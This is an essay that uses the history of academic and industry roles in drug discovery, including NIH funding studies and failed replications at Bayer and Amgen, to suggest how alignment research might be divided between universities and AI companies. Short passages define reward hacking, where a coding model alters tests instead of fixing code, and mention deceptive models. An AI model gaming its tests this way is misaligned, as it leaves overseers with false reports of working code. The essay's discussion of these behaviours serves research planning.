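# What academic and industry roles in drug discovery suggest for alignment research

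## How drugs are developed, what alignment research involves, and what comparative advantage means

Drug discovery is the search for new medicines, and drug development is the longer process of showing that a candidate is safe and works. Universities and companies have divided this work since the late nineteenth century, leaving a long record of what each did well and what happened when one checked the other's work. Alignment research, a much younger field, is work on making AI systems pursue the goals and follow the limits their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do.

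A few companies build the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These companies also hold most of the compute, the processing capacity for training, running and studying models. Universities therefore need to work out which alignment research to do, and how grants or better access to the companies' models would change the answer. They have faced a similar question in medicine for decades, because few universities have the money or staff to bring a drug to market on their own.

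### The stages of drug development

Drug development usually starts from basic biology, the study of how the body works and what goes wrong in disease. Academic scientists have made most of the discoveries. *Academia and industry* (Flier, 2019) cites a review of the transformative medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1985 and 2009. The ideas behind the vast majority came from academic research, most of it supported by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research. Few of the discoveries immediately suggested a drug, and companies usually started developing one only after several findings had built on one another over decades.

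Researchers use this biology to choose a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. They then test whether acting on the target changes the disease, a step called target validation, before anyone pays for trials in people. Hughes, Rees and colleagues (2011), in *Principles of early drug discovery*, count this among the most important steps, since drugs fail in patients mainly because they do not work or are not safe. In one of their examples, mice that lacked P2X7, a protein channel in cell membranes, still felt ordinary pain but did not develop the heightened sensitivity that inflammation and nerve damage normally cause. Researchers at Abbott Laboratories instead tested a related protein, P2X3, by giving rats a synthetic strand that stopped cells from making it. The rats' pain responses fell, then returned when the dosing ended. Each technique has its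 own flaw. For example, an animal that has lacked a gene since conception may have compensated for the loss. Hughes and colleagues therefore put more trust in a target that has been validated with several techniques.

In compound design, chemists try to make a molecule that acts on the target and also behaves like a medicine. Laboratories screen large collections of compounds for "hits", then alter the best hits step by step to make them more potent and selective. Roy (2018) writes in *Early Probe and Drug Discovery in Academia* that the full sequence takes place mostly in large pharmaceutical companies, while academic laboratories look for probes, molecules used as tools for studying a target. But Hughes and colleagues describe how an NIH programme helped academic centres build compound libraries and screening equipment of the kind only industry used to have, and how people with industrial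 skills helped make the centres work.

Developers use animal tests to judge whether a compound is safe enough to try in people. These tests are no longer the only way to do so. In a September 2026 rule, the FDA (2026) clarified that developers may use human cells, computer models and other methods where suitable. The rule does not abolish animal studies or lower the standard of evidence.

Trials in people follow, in three phases. The figures below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research.

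| Phase | People | Length | What the trial asks | Drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | What dose can the body tolerate, and with what immediate side effects? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Are there early signs of benefit, and is the drug safe in patients? | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does the drug help a defined group of patients, and what rarer or slower harms appear? | 25–30% |

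These rates, multiplied, imply that 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs entering phase 1 reach the market, which fits Flier's figure of under 10%. Flier says that a new drug costs more than two billion dollars on average, including failures and the cost of capital, and takes more than ten years to go from preclinical work to approval. Some critics object to counting the failures. Flier defends counting them and argues that the public underrates what companies contribute. He declares holdings in drug companies. Public and private funders divide their money very differently among the stages.

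A regulator approves a drug for sale if the evidence of benefit is strong enough and the harms are acceptable. The FDA used to require two large controlled trials in most cases. In February 2026 its leaders announced a new default of one such trial plus confirmatory evidence, for instance from related drugs or ordinary medical records. A nonbinding draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026), followed in June. Practice had already shifted by then. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 approvals were most often based on a single study. Industry sponsored a growing share of the studies, and the NIH supported fewer.

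A second trial was built-in replication. Chew and Hauke, in Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* (2026), suppose that a supply or conduct failure has a 4% chance of ruining a trial. The chance of having no intact trial is then 0.16% with two independent trials and 4% with one, which is 25 times as high, so whoever re-examines a single trial has more to catch.

Monitoring after approval is meant to detect harms that appear once many more people take the drug, and for longer. The FDA acknowledges in *Step 5*, a companion guide, that nobody can have complete information about a drug's safety when it is approved. The agency collects reports of problems from manufacturers, health professionals and patients, searches health records and insurance claims for warning signs, and can add cautions to a drug's label.

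### Five kinds of alignment research

Alignment research has roots in philosophical arguments about machines far more intelligent than people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces how *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned such worries into a technical agenda. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes alignment as an open scientific problem. The work divides roughly into theory, the discovery of model behaviours, tests of methods, large training experiments and independent evaluation. A project can involve several of these, but they differ considerably in what they require.

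Theorists study what it would mean for a system to be aligned and how training could fail to make it so. A standard distinction is between outer alignment, which is whether the goal that developers train for matches what they want, and inner alignment, which is whether the trained system pursues that goal or another that looked the same during training. Theorists can work without a frontier model, and often without any model, until they need to find out which of the predicted failures occur in practice.

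Some alignment researchers look for model behaviours that nobody intended. A well-known example is reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a shortcut. A coding model, for instance, might alter the tests instead of fixing the program. Researchers can do much of this work with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, inspect and alter. A small team can retrain one and observe what changes. Some behaviours may appear only in frontier models, the most capable ones, but paid access to a released frontier model is often enough to find them.

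Testing a method means checking whether it does what its proponents say. One method to test is interpretability, the study of a model's internal components. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) recommends it as a way to confirm that training on human ratings has had the intended effect, but warns that a wrong or incomplete interpretation can produce false confidence in a model's safety, so interpretability itself needs testing. Another is scalable oversight, which breaks a task that is too hard to judge into parts that are easier to judge, often with AI systems doing some of the judging. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests having experts set the right answers, then measuring how far a given procedure helps non-experts reach them. This test depends more on experts' time than on compute.

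Most such tests can run on open-weight models, but a method that works on a small model may still fail on a large one. The open-weight model stands in for the frontier model much as a mouse stands in for a patient. How useful either substitute is depends on its predictive validity, meaning how closely the result of a cheap test tracks the outcome that matters.

Large training experiments test the effects of changing how a model is trained, at or near full scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes ideas such as making training environments more varied and building systems that make predictions without acting as agents, which could help oversee less trustworthy systems. A university can try a small version of either, but only a frontier-scale run can show whether the effect holds at the frontier, and nearly everyone outside the AI companies lacks the compute for one.

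Independent evaluation is assessment by people whom the developer does not control and whose conclusions it cannot veto. They test how a particular model behaves and whether the developer's account of its safety is accurate. Evaluators of frontier models need access to the model itself, but not the compute to build one. They can often buy the access they need to a released model. For an internal model, one that only the company's own staff use, they depend on an access arrangement, the terms on which outsiders may use a company's models, data, materials or internal documents. Without such an arrangement, even a university with a generous compute grant cannot examine an internal model.

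Alignment researchers also have no test as firm as a phase 3 trial, in which investigators can count deaths or heart attacks. They often have to infer alignment from proxies, such as a score on a test of honesty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* counts this kind of inference among the hard-to-grade tasks that are common throughout the field. It mainly warns that AI agents doing alignment research will produce convincing work with undetected systematic errors, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone, and that these errors will be harder to spot than human ones. If that is right, cheap AI labour will produce more results than can be competently checked.

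### Universities are only some of the outsiders

Nonprofit research groups, such as the model evaluator METR, do much of the alignment work outside AI companies. A nonprofit can hire full-time engineers, keep them on one project and drop a line of work that has stopped being useful. It has no students to train and often depends on a few donors. University researchers are freer to pursue a question for years, and they train the people whom everybody else hires. In Flier's account of academic medicine, university researchers win funding and promotion through publication and individual credit, whereas company scientists work in teams towards a shared product. A careful replication that confirms someone else's result earns little such credit.

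In the US, one government agency, the NIH, funds medical research, and another, the FDA, decides whether the resulting products can be sold. In AI, the UK government's AI Security Institute both tests models and funds outside research.

These differences limit which lessons carry over from medicine. If a university did some medical task well because it had no stake in the drug, a nonprofit evaluator with no stake in the model might do the equivalent task equally well. But if the university succeeded because it had teaching hospitals or decades of expertise, the lesson may not apply to nonprofits, or even to a computer science department.

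### Comparative advantage

Economists assign tasks by comparative advantage. The party with a comparative advantage in a task is the one that gives up the least other valuable work to do it, even if another party does the task better.

Suppose that in a year a company team can produce either 4 large training results or 3 replications of earlier findings, and a university team can produce either 0.5 training results or 2 replications. The company is better at both. But the company gives up 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.33, training results for each replication, while the university gives up only 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.25, so the university has the comparative advantage in replication.

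If each team splits its year evenly between the two tasks, together they produce 2.25 training results and 2.5 replications. If the university instead spends the whole year on replication, it produces 2 replications. The company can then produce the remaining half a replication in two months and spend the other ten on training. Together they still produce 2.5 replications, but 3.33 training results instead of 2.25.

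The numbers are invented, but they can illustrate the effects of grants and access. Suppose a compute grant let the university team produce 2 training results a year instead of 0.5. It would then give up 1 training result for each replication, still less than the company's 1.33, so it should go on replicating. The advantage would switch only if the grant raised its training output above about 2.67 a year. The university could also lose its advantage in replication without getting better at training. If the company withheld the models and data that replication requires, and the university's output fell below 0.375 replications a year while its training output stayed at 0.5, the university would give up more training results per replication than the company does.

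The arithmetic leaves out two important things. First, it counts a replication by the company as equal to one by the university, although a company that checks its own product has a reason to want a particular answer. That is an argument for outside checking even where outsiders are slow and expensive. Second, it assumes that somebody assigns the work sensibly. In practice, company managers, grant committees and academics building their careers decide who does what, and each has other aims.

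Nobody has measured the real figures for alignment research. Medicine can suggest where the advantages may lie, but it cannot prove that AI follows the same pattern. A drug takes a decade to develop and stays the same molecule throughout, while a developer may replace a frontier model within months, perhaps before an outside team has finished studying it. Suggestions from medicine are therefore hypotheses about alignment research, and they are useful only if someone can say in advance what result would count against them.

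## Who paid for each stage of the drugs approved from 2010 to 2019

To find out who paid for each stage of drug development, researchers start from drugs on the market and trace the science behind them back to its funders. *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* (Zhou, Jackson and Ledley, 2023) does this for 387 drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2019, excluding vaccines, diagnostic products and products made from blood or tissue.

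### Tracing grants to drugs

They first searched PubMed, a public index of medical papers, for the name of every drug and every known target. They counted papers that named the drug as applied research and papers that named only the target as basic research. The searches returned about 272,000 papers on the drugs and 2.3 million on their 235 targets.

Next they looked up each paper in the NIH's grant database. If a grant had supported the paper, they counted one year of that grant's funding, normally for the year the paper was published. A five-year grant that led to papers on a target in two different years therefore added two years of funding to the total.

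Zhou and colleagues found NIH-funded work behind 386 of the 387 drugs, at a total cost of $247.3 billion. About 85% of the money went to research on targets and 15% to research on the drugs themselves. That 15% includes trials in people, which took $8.1 billion, or 3.3% of the total.

The figure of 386 is less impressive than it looks, because the NIH funds so much research on human biology that a search for almost any target will find some of it, and because about 86% of the papers had no linked NIH grant. The method is better at showing how the NIH divided its money among stages than at showing that a particular drug needed it. The trial figure is probably too low, because the method counts only one year of funding for a trial that may have run for several, and misses trials with unpublished results.

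Zhou and colleagues then compared the NIH's trial spending with two published estimates of what companies spend. The last column below is recalculated from their totals.

| Phase | NIH spending | Drugs supported | NIH average per supported drug, as a share of industry's average | The same share if the NIH money is spread over all 387 drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.5 billion | 105 | About 25% | About 7% |
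| 2 | $3.5 billion | 158 | 21–23% | About 9% |
| 3 | $2.6 billion | 198 | About 4% | About 2% |

The published shares overstate the NIH's part because they average its spending over only the drugs it supported in each phase. By either measure, the share is smallest in phase 3. The NIH spent more on phase 3 than on phase 1 and supported more drugs there, but its share fell because the companies' costs rose so steeply. For 60 of the drugs, Zhou and colleagues could use an estimate based on company accounts, in which the average cost per drug was $55 million for phase 1 and $298 million for phase 3.

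The NIH also funded trials differently from its other research. Over 90% of the trial money went through cooperative agreements and grants to centres, which mostly support trial networks, clinical sites and shared staff. Projects proposed by individual investigators received 3.3% of the trial money, compared with about 40% of the NIH's spending on basic and applied research as a whole. A professor can study a target with an ordinary grant, but academics who took part in trials mostly relied on existing institutions.

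### What a new drug cost the public

Galkina Cleary, Jackson and colleagues (2023) used much the same method in *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* to calculate the NIH's spending per drug. They studied 356 drugs from the same decade, excluding those that act on microbes. By the time the FDA approved the first drug to act on a new target, the NIH had spent an average of $1.44 billion on the science behind it, mostly on understanding the target.

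Once the research on a target is public, however, any company can use it. Galkina Cleary and colleagues found that targets with at least one approved drug had 2.85 on average. They divided the average cost of research on a new target, $1,345 million, by 2.85, which gives $472 million per drug. They then added $52 million for research on the drug itself and $75 million for trials of candidates that failed, for a total of $599 million in NIH spending per approval.

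The choice between the two figures affects how the NIH compares with industry. One estimate that Galkina Cleary and colleagues cite puts industry's average spending at $1.5 billion per drug including failures, or $2.8 billion with the cost of capital. Their conclusion that the NIH invested no less than industry is based on the cost of the first drug for each target. When the cost of the research is shared among drugs, the NIH's spending per drug falls below the industry average. The larger NIH figure is more useful to a government deciding whether to open up a new target, since it has to pay for all the research before anyone knows how many drugs will follow. The smaller one is a better guide to what the public paid towards a typical drug.

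A phase 3 trial produces much less knowledge that others can use. Other companies may learn something about the target, but the trial mainly shows whether one drug works, and a competitor with a different molecule will usually have to run its own.

### Who invented the drugs

Funding research that leads to a drug is different from inventing the drug. In *Role of global public sector research in discovering new drugs and vaccines*, Stevens, Benson and colleagues (2023) counted a drug as a public-sector invention if a university, research hospital, nonprofit institute or government laboratory had created intellectual property specific to that product, usually a patent, and licensed it to a company. By this test, public institutions around the world had invented, at least in part, 364 drugs that the FDA approved by the end of 2016. The median time from discovery to approval was 12.5 years.

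Twenty-three of the 364 were vaccines. According to Stevens and colleagues, public institutions invented nearly all the important new vaccines of the previous 30 years. The public role was largest here, where companies have less commercial incentive because vaccines are expensive to manufacture and it is hard to predict how many healthy people will take them.

The count of 364 includes some repetition. Two academic collaborations discovered that a class of compounds could treat type 2 diabetes, and four companies turned that one finding into 12 approved products. Stevens and colleagues also left out inventions that made whole classes of drugs possible, so their count excludes some of the most widely used public inventions. One was a method of making antibodies covered by the Cabilly patent, which every maker of an antibody drug had to license until it expired in 2018.

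The figure of 364 is a count, not a share of all drugs. Stevens and colleagues list earlier estimates of that share, which range from under 7% to about 30%, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

| What counted as a public contribution | Which drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The drug did not originate in industry | 284 new drugs approved 1990–1999 | 6.7% |
| A public institution owned a patent on the drug | 379 new drugs approved 1988–2005 | 9% |
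| A public institution owned a patent on the drug | Those of the 379 that received priority review | 17.4% |
| The inventors worked at universities | The scientifically innovative drugs among 252 approved 1998–2007 | 30% |

If an academic invents a drug and assigns the patent to a company, a count based on inventors' employers includes the drug as academic, but a count based on patent owners does not. The public share also depends on which drugs are counted. The FDA gives priority review to drugs that promise a significant improvement over existing treatment. Public institutions owned patents on a far larger share of these drugs than of the others, where their share was 3.1%. Their overall share can therefore be low even if they play a large role in the drugs that matter most to patients.

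### Would companies have developed the drugs anyway?

None of these counts shows what would have happened without the public money. In 2025 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat approached that question by asking which later drugs were linked to research that a smaller NIH would not have funded. They assumed a 40% cut, the size the Trump administration had proposed. Congress rejected the proposal in February 2026 and raised the NIH's funding by about 1%, according to *The Reality Of Clinical Research Federal Funding Cuts* (Garzone, 2026).

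The NIH scores grant applications to decide which to fund. Using the scores for 1980 to 2007, the economists identified the lowest-ranked 40% of funded research, which they called "at risk". They then searched the patents on 557 small-molecule drugs that the FDA approved from 2000 to 2023, as MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* explains. Outsiders rarely get to use the NIH's scores. When they do, the NIH can veto what they publish, according to Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025).

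Forty of the 557 drugs had patents that directly acknowledged NIH grants, and for 14 of them, at least one of those grants was at risk. The patents on 331 drugs had an indirect link, citing at least one NIH-funded paper, and the patents on 286, just over half of all the drugs, cited at least one paper from an at-risk grant.

A patent can cite a paper for many reasons, and the economists caution that a citation does not make the research indispensable, so the citations don't prove that half the drugs depended on the at-risk grants. Another funder might have paid for the work, or another laboratory might have reached the same result a few years later. The economists therefore tried a stricter test, counting only drugs for which at least a quarter of the cited papers came from at-risk grants. Sixty-five drugs, or 11.7%, passed. This threshold is also imperfect, because a patent might cite 50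 papers of which only one was essential.

The counts could also be too low, because they leave out vaccines and other biological products, as well as research that influenced a drug only through later research. One of the 286 drugs is Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of a form of leukaemia. Its developer, Brian Druker, said in Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut may thwart new medicines* that the work would have been impossible without earlier NIH-funded research. He named the discovery of BCR-ABL, the abnormal protein that Gleevec blocks, and the earlier methods for mapping and cloning genes. This is better evidence of dependence than a citation, but it concerns one drug and does not show that the at-risk papers were the ones Druker needed.

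Evidence on what happens when funding changes is more useful than either. Sampat's *Taking Stock* reviews a study by Azoulay and colleagues of research areas that received extra NIH money because of quirks in the review procedure. Since the extra money was a windfall, they could separate its effect from that of an area's scientific promise. Each additional $10 million led to 2.3 more private-sector patents. About half of the effect appeared in diseases other than those the money was meant for, so even the NIH could not tell in advance who would use the research.

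Patents are an early step toward a medicine. Another study in Sampat's review found that more NIH funding for a disease was associated with more drugs entering phase 1 trials, but it found no robust effect on phase 3. This matches the pattern of spending, although another factor may have drawn both the NIH and companies to the same diseases. Sampat, who also worked on the study of a 40% cut, writes that citation links need further validation.

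The Congressional Budget Office (2025) forecast the effects of a smaller cut, a permanent 10% reduction in NIH funding. It expected the loss of outside preclinical research to eventually reduce the number of new drugs by about 4.5%, or roughly two a year (Denver Gazette, *Congressional forecaster says Trump health research cuts would lead to fewer new drugs*, 2025). Most of the reduction would come in the second and third decades. Multiplying by four gives a crude estimate of 18% for a 40% cut, which is between the economists' 11.7% and 51% but nearer the lower figure. Overall, the evidence suggests that public research made a real difference to how many drugs companies developed, but a much smaller one than the citation count implies.

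### The dispute over credit

In the US this question is political, because some critics of drug prices argue that Americans pay twice for medicines, first as taxpayers and then as patients. *Public research funding and pharmaceutical prices* (Conti, David and colleagues, 2020) rejects this argument. It accepts that public money pays for essential basic science, but gives companies the great majority of the credit for turning that science into treatments. It cites a study of 26 transformative drugs and drug classes, which found that the public sector had supported key basic research for 19 of them and contributed to the discovery of a treatment in 11, but could claim sole credit for the discovery in only four.

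Schulthess, Bowen and colleagues (2022), in *The Relative Contributions of NIH and Private Sector Funding*, make a stronger case for industry. They object to starting from approved drugs, because doing so ignores the money that companies spend on drugs that fail. Instead, they started from 23,230 NIH grants awarded in 2000 and followed the resulting patents forward. The patents led to 41 treatments that reached trials, and the FDA approved 18 of them. Those 18 received $0.67 billion of NIH funding and $44.3 billion of private funding, by their count. Treatments with more private funding were more likely to win approval, while more NIH funding made no statistically significant difference.

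The private total in this comparison includes money from share sales and acquisitions, which is not the same as research spending, and omits much of what companies spent internally. One cancer drug, Trodelvy, accounts for $22.5 billion of the total. The link between private money and approval is hard to interpret because investors put more money into drugs that already look likely to succeed. The statistical analysis also covers only 40 treatments.

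A more basic flaw in the NIH total is that it includes only grants linked to a patent. Ledley and Galkina Cleary (2023), in *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs*, show how much this leaves out. They looked for patents that protected any of 313 drugs approved from 2010 to 2019 and came from NIH-funded projects, and found them for 34 drugs. The projects behind those patents accounted for 0.59% of the $164 billion the NIH had spent on research related to the 313 drugs. A patent applicant has to explain how to make and use an invention, but someone studying how a protein works often has no product in mind. Companies learn of that work by reading papers and hiring the people who did it.

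Fred Ledley is an author of the two NIH spending studies and of the article that gives companies most of the credit for new treatments. These positions are compatible because public funders paid for a large part of the knowledge and companies paid for nearly all the late testing. A drug needs both, so no calculation can divide the credit fairly. For deciding who should do what next, what each side would achieve with more money matters more than credit, and the windfall study is more informative about that than any of the totals.

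### Joint projects at Merck

Academic and company work are often hard to separate, even within a single project. *Advancing Drug Discovery through Academia–Industry Collaborations* (Li and Kalyani, 2026) describes about five years of joint projects between university laboratories and chemists at Merck, where both authors work.

In several collaborations with universities, Merck provided the capacity to test an academic idea at scale. With a group at Princeton, it tested 721 additives to find any that would improve a reaction chemists use to join parts of drug molecules. A cheap compound called phthalimide raised the yield across many starting materials, and follow-up experiments suggested why. The screen was practical only because Merck had equipment for running large numbers of tiny reactions. In a project with MIT, Merck made about 4,000 compounds to generate data, and the academics built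 machine-learning models that predict which reactions will work.

Sometimes the university had the specialised equipment or skill. A laboratory at Boston University already had tests for the enzyme that a common respiratory virus uses to copy itself. Merck contributed compounds that block the enzyme and detailed images of how they bind to it.

A project between Merck and Stanford aimed to predict how the body would absorb and break down a compound. The main obstacle was access to data, because the best data were Merck's own confidential records. A Stanford graduate student joined Merck as a part-time contractor, which gave the student access to the records and the company's computers. The resulting model did better than Merck's existing ones on a set of 31 properties, and Merck later built a related system that its chemists now use widely. Without the contract, the student could have designed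 the method but not tested it on real drug candidates.

Li and Kalyani write that the legal agreement alone can take several months to a year for a collaboration that typically lasts two or three years. They chose their examples to illustrate success, so readers cannot tell from the article how often such projects fail or what academics were unable to publish. All the examples come from the stages before trials in people. A company can lend a university group some equipment or data at modest cost in those stages, but it cannot provide a phase 3 trial in the same way.

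### A suggestion for alignment research

The spending record suggests that people outside AI companies will contribute most to alignment by producing knowledge that many developers can use, and least where one large test makes up most of the cost. An explanation of why a certain kind of training produces deceptive models would help every developer, much as research on a drug target helps every company that makes drugs for it. A full-scale training run to test whether a method works on one company's next model is more like a phase 3 trial.

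However, spending patterns are only indirect evidence of comparative advantage. Companies pay for phase 3 trials partly because they will own the drug, and universities can run large trials when they have the resources, as one did with RECOVERY, a trial of Covid-19 treatments.

To test this suggestion, someone could list the alignment methods that frontier developers use in, say, 2028, and record where each method's main idea came from, who paid for its largest test and how many developers adopted it. If the suggestion is right, outsiders will account for a larger share of the ideas than of the large tests, and a larger share of the methods that several developers use than of those that only one does. If outsiders' ideas mostly stay unused, or if their most influential work is large training runs, the suggestion is wrong.

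The test should be based on asking the developers' own researchers which outside findings changed what they did, rather than on citations, which have the same problems here as in drug patents. This requires the companies' cooperation because they can keep their training methods secret, whereas the FDA publishes a list of the patents that protect most conventional drugs. The test should also record how long each idea took to reach a working model, because a delay close to the 12.5-year median for publicly invented drugs would be far too long for AI.

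## Drug targets from published studies that companies could not reproduce

Most of the NIH money behind new drugs paid for research on targets, and companies learn about much of that research from papers. Before a company spends heavily on a target, its own scientists usually repeat the key experiments. In 2011 and 2012, scientists at Bayer and Amgen reported that they could not reproduce most of the published findings they had checked.

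### The checks at Bayer and Amgen

Success rates in phase 2 trials had recently fallen from 28% to 18%. Trials failed most often because the drug did not work, and scientists at Bayer suspected that many of the targets were wrong. In *Believe it or not* (2011), Prinz, Schlange and Asadullah describe a survey of the company's target validation projects over the previous four years. Twenty-three laboratory heads reported on 67 projects, 47 of them in cancer and the rest in women's health and cardiovascular disease. The main published data agreed completely with Bayer's results in only 20–25% of the projects. In almost two-thirds, inconsistencies delayed the project considerably or, more often, led Bayer to end it.

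Bayer had started these projects because the published data looked exciting, so they are not a random sample of biology research. The scientists judged for themselves how well the results agreed, and the article gives no statistical threshold for agreement. In practice, a finding failed if the evidence was too weak to justify spending more on the target.

Some findings failed even when Bayer repeated the published procedure exactly, and those that did hold up also held in other models, so differences in cells or tests are unlikely to explain all the failures. The scientists could not identify reliable findings by the prestige of the journal or the number of independent groups that had published on the target, although 67 projects are too few to rule out a modest relationship. Prinz and colleagues do not allege fraud, and they accept that other laboratories might fail to reproduce Bayer's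 results.

Amgen's success rate was even lower, at 11%. *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012) reports that over about a decade the company's cancer and blood researchers tried to confirm 53 "landmark" papers and succeeded with six. They had chosen papers that described something completely new, such as a fresh way to attack a cancer, and they expected some to fail. When one did, they tried to contact the original authors, exchange materials and repeat the experiment under the authors' direction, occasionally in the original laboratory.

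Begley and Ellis noticed that in the studies that could be reproduced, the researchers had paid close attention to controls, to their own possible bias and to describing all their data. In the other studies, the people analysing the data often knew which samples had been treated, and the papers frequently presented the result of a single experiment.

Amgen also required findings to hold in additional models, because a drug programme needs an effect that occurs in more than one cell line or strain of mouse. A result could therefore be true as published and still fail Amgen's test. For this reason, and because Amgen chose surprising papers, 11% is a poor estimate of how much cancer research is true. It is a better estimate of how often such a paper gives a company a finding it can build on.

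Outsiders cannot examine either company's figures closely. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* that, for commercial reasons, both companies released very little about which findings had failed or how they had tested them. According to Begley and Ellis, some of the failed papers had led to hundreds of further publications that never tested the original claim, and some had led to trials in patients. Because of the secrecy, researchers working on those targets could not learn from Amgen's article that they should stop.

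### Two open replication projects

From 2013 to 2020, Errington and colleagues tried to do this kind of checking in public through the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. They used citations and readership to pick 53 of the most influential papers published between 2010 and 2012, and chose 193 experiments from them to repeat. Reviewers had to approve each protocol before the experiments began, and later judged the finished work without regard to whether the original result had replicated.

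The team completed 50 of the 193 experiments, or 26%. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. None of the papers gave enough detail for the team to repeat an experiment without asking the authors. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help at all or did not reply. For 68%, the team could not obtain the data needed to calculate the original effect size. Once laboratory work started, two-thirds of the protocols needed changes, and the team could make only 41% of those changes.

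The completed experiments covered 158 effects. Where the original study had reported a positive effect, the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller. Errington and colleagues could assess 112 of the effects against five statistical criteria, and 46% of these passed at least three. The pass rate was 40% for positive effects and 80% where the original study had found no effect.

Many of the original findings were probably not pure noise. About 79% of the positive effects went in the same direction when the experiments were repeated, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But drug developers also need to know how large an effect is, because a real effect that is far smaller than reported may be too weak to base a treatment on.

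Finishing the other 143 experiments could have raised or lowered the success rate. Among the finished experiments, Errington and colleagues found no consistent link between success and whether the original authors had shared materials or how well they had answered questions. This gives little support to the suspicion that authors with weak results were less willing to help.

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative studied a broader range of papers, selecting 60 experiments from articles that scientists in Brazil had published between 1998 and 2017. Twenty experiments used each of three common methods: a cell survival test, a gene activity measurement and a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. The initiative assigned each experiment to three laboratories, which worked from the published methods without seeing the original article or its results. The project's budget was about $208,000, according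 to eLife's *Reproducibility*, an interview with the organisers.

The laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications. A committee that could not see the results rejected 53 of the replications, mostly for departures from the protocol, errors in defining the experimental unit or too few samples. That left 90 valid replications of 45 experiments. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026) reports success rates of 20% to 44% across five criteria, replacing slightly different figures from the 2025 preprint. The median difference between the compared groups was 80% in the original experiments and 8% in the replications. Some decline was to be expected, because the organisers had chosen only experiments with statistically significant results.

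Measurements also varied more in the replications than in the original experiments, so many replications had too few samples to detect the original effect reliably. When the organisers counted only the 35 experiments with enough statistical power, success rates were between 26% and 38% on three of the criteria, so low power does not explain most of the failures.

| Check | What the researchers chose | What they completed | What held up |
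|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer | Published data behind the company's own projects | 67 projects | 20–25% agreed completely |
| Amgen | 53 cancer papers that reported something new | 53 papers | 11% of papers |
| Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology | 193 experiments from 53 influential papers | 50 experiments from 23 papers | 46% of 112 effects |
| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative | 60 experiments using three common methods | Valid replications of 45 experiments | 20–44% of experiments |

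These rates measure different things, so they are not evidence that one field or country is more reliable than another. Still, they show that a company would be unwise to rely on a published target without checking it.

The Brazilian project also suggests that universities do not have a comparative advantage in replication by default. The laboratories had no reason to want a particular answer, but their replications of the same experiment differed considerably from one another, and they departed from their registered protocols in 95% of the replications. The organisers told eLife that most academic laboratories are not used to confirmatory work, in which scientists commit to a protocol in advance and keep to it, and that institutions would have to build teams for it.

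### Who needs the finding to be true

Academics advance by publishing, and Begley and Ellis write that journal editors and reviewers often prefer a simple and complete story, which tempts researchers to leave out experiments that do not fit. Academics usually do not have to turn their findings into drugs themselves, so they can build successful careers on findings that later fail. Saqib, Demaree and colleagues (2024) observe in *The fate of drug discovery in academia* that academics find it easier to publish a promising compound and move to another study than to wait for a company to test it in patients.

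A company about to pay for trials will lose money if the finding behind them is false. At Bayer, checking a finding sometimes took three or four full-time staff between six and twelve months. That is expensive for a university laboratory, but it is small compared with a company's cost of developing a drug for a single target, which Prinz and colleagues estimate could eventually reach hundreds of millions of euros.

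This incentive has limits. A company benefits from knowing that a target is wrong but gains little by telling competitors. Once it has a drug to sell, it also has a reason to want favourable results, which can bias the trials it sponsors.

Checks can also reject good targets. In a commentary on the cancer project, Kane and Kimmelman ask how much society loses from treatments missed this way, compared with false leads. Nobody can answer this from the company data, because a company that drops a good target after a failed check will rarely learn of its mistake.

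### Evidence from human genetics

Repeating an animal experiment shows whether an effect is real in the animal. A company wants to know whether a protein affects disease in people, and genetic studies can come closer to answering that. Some people inherit a gene variant that makes a protein more or less active. If they develop a disease more or less often than other people, the protein probably plays a part in the disease.

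In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) measured how well genetic evidence separates successful drug programmes from failures. They compared 29,476 target-disease pairs from a commercial database with 81,939 gene-trait pairs from genetic studies. They counted a target as genetically supported if its gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one, and 7.3% of the target-disease pairs had this support. From phase 1 to launch, supported pairs succeeded 2.6 times as often as unsupported ones. As a rough illustration, if 10% of all programmes succeed and 7% have genetic support, about 23% of supported programmes would succeed, compared with 9% of unsupported ones.

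The ratio rose to 3.7 for evidence from single-gene diseases, perhaps because scientists can be more certain which gene is responsible. In most disease areas, genetic support made the most difference in phases 2 and 3, when a drug has to show that it works. The size of the genetic effect did not significantly affect the ratio, so a variant that changes the risk of disease only slightly can still help identify a good target.

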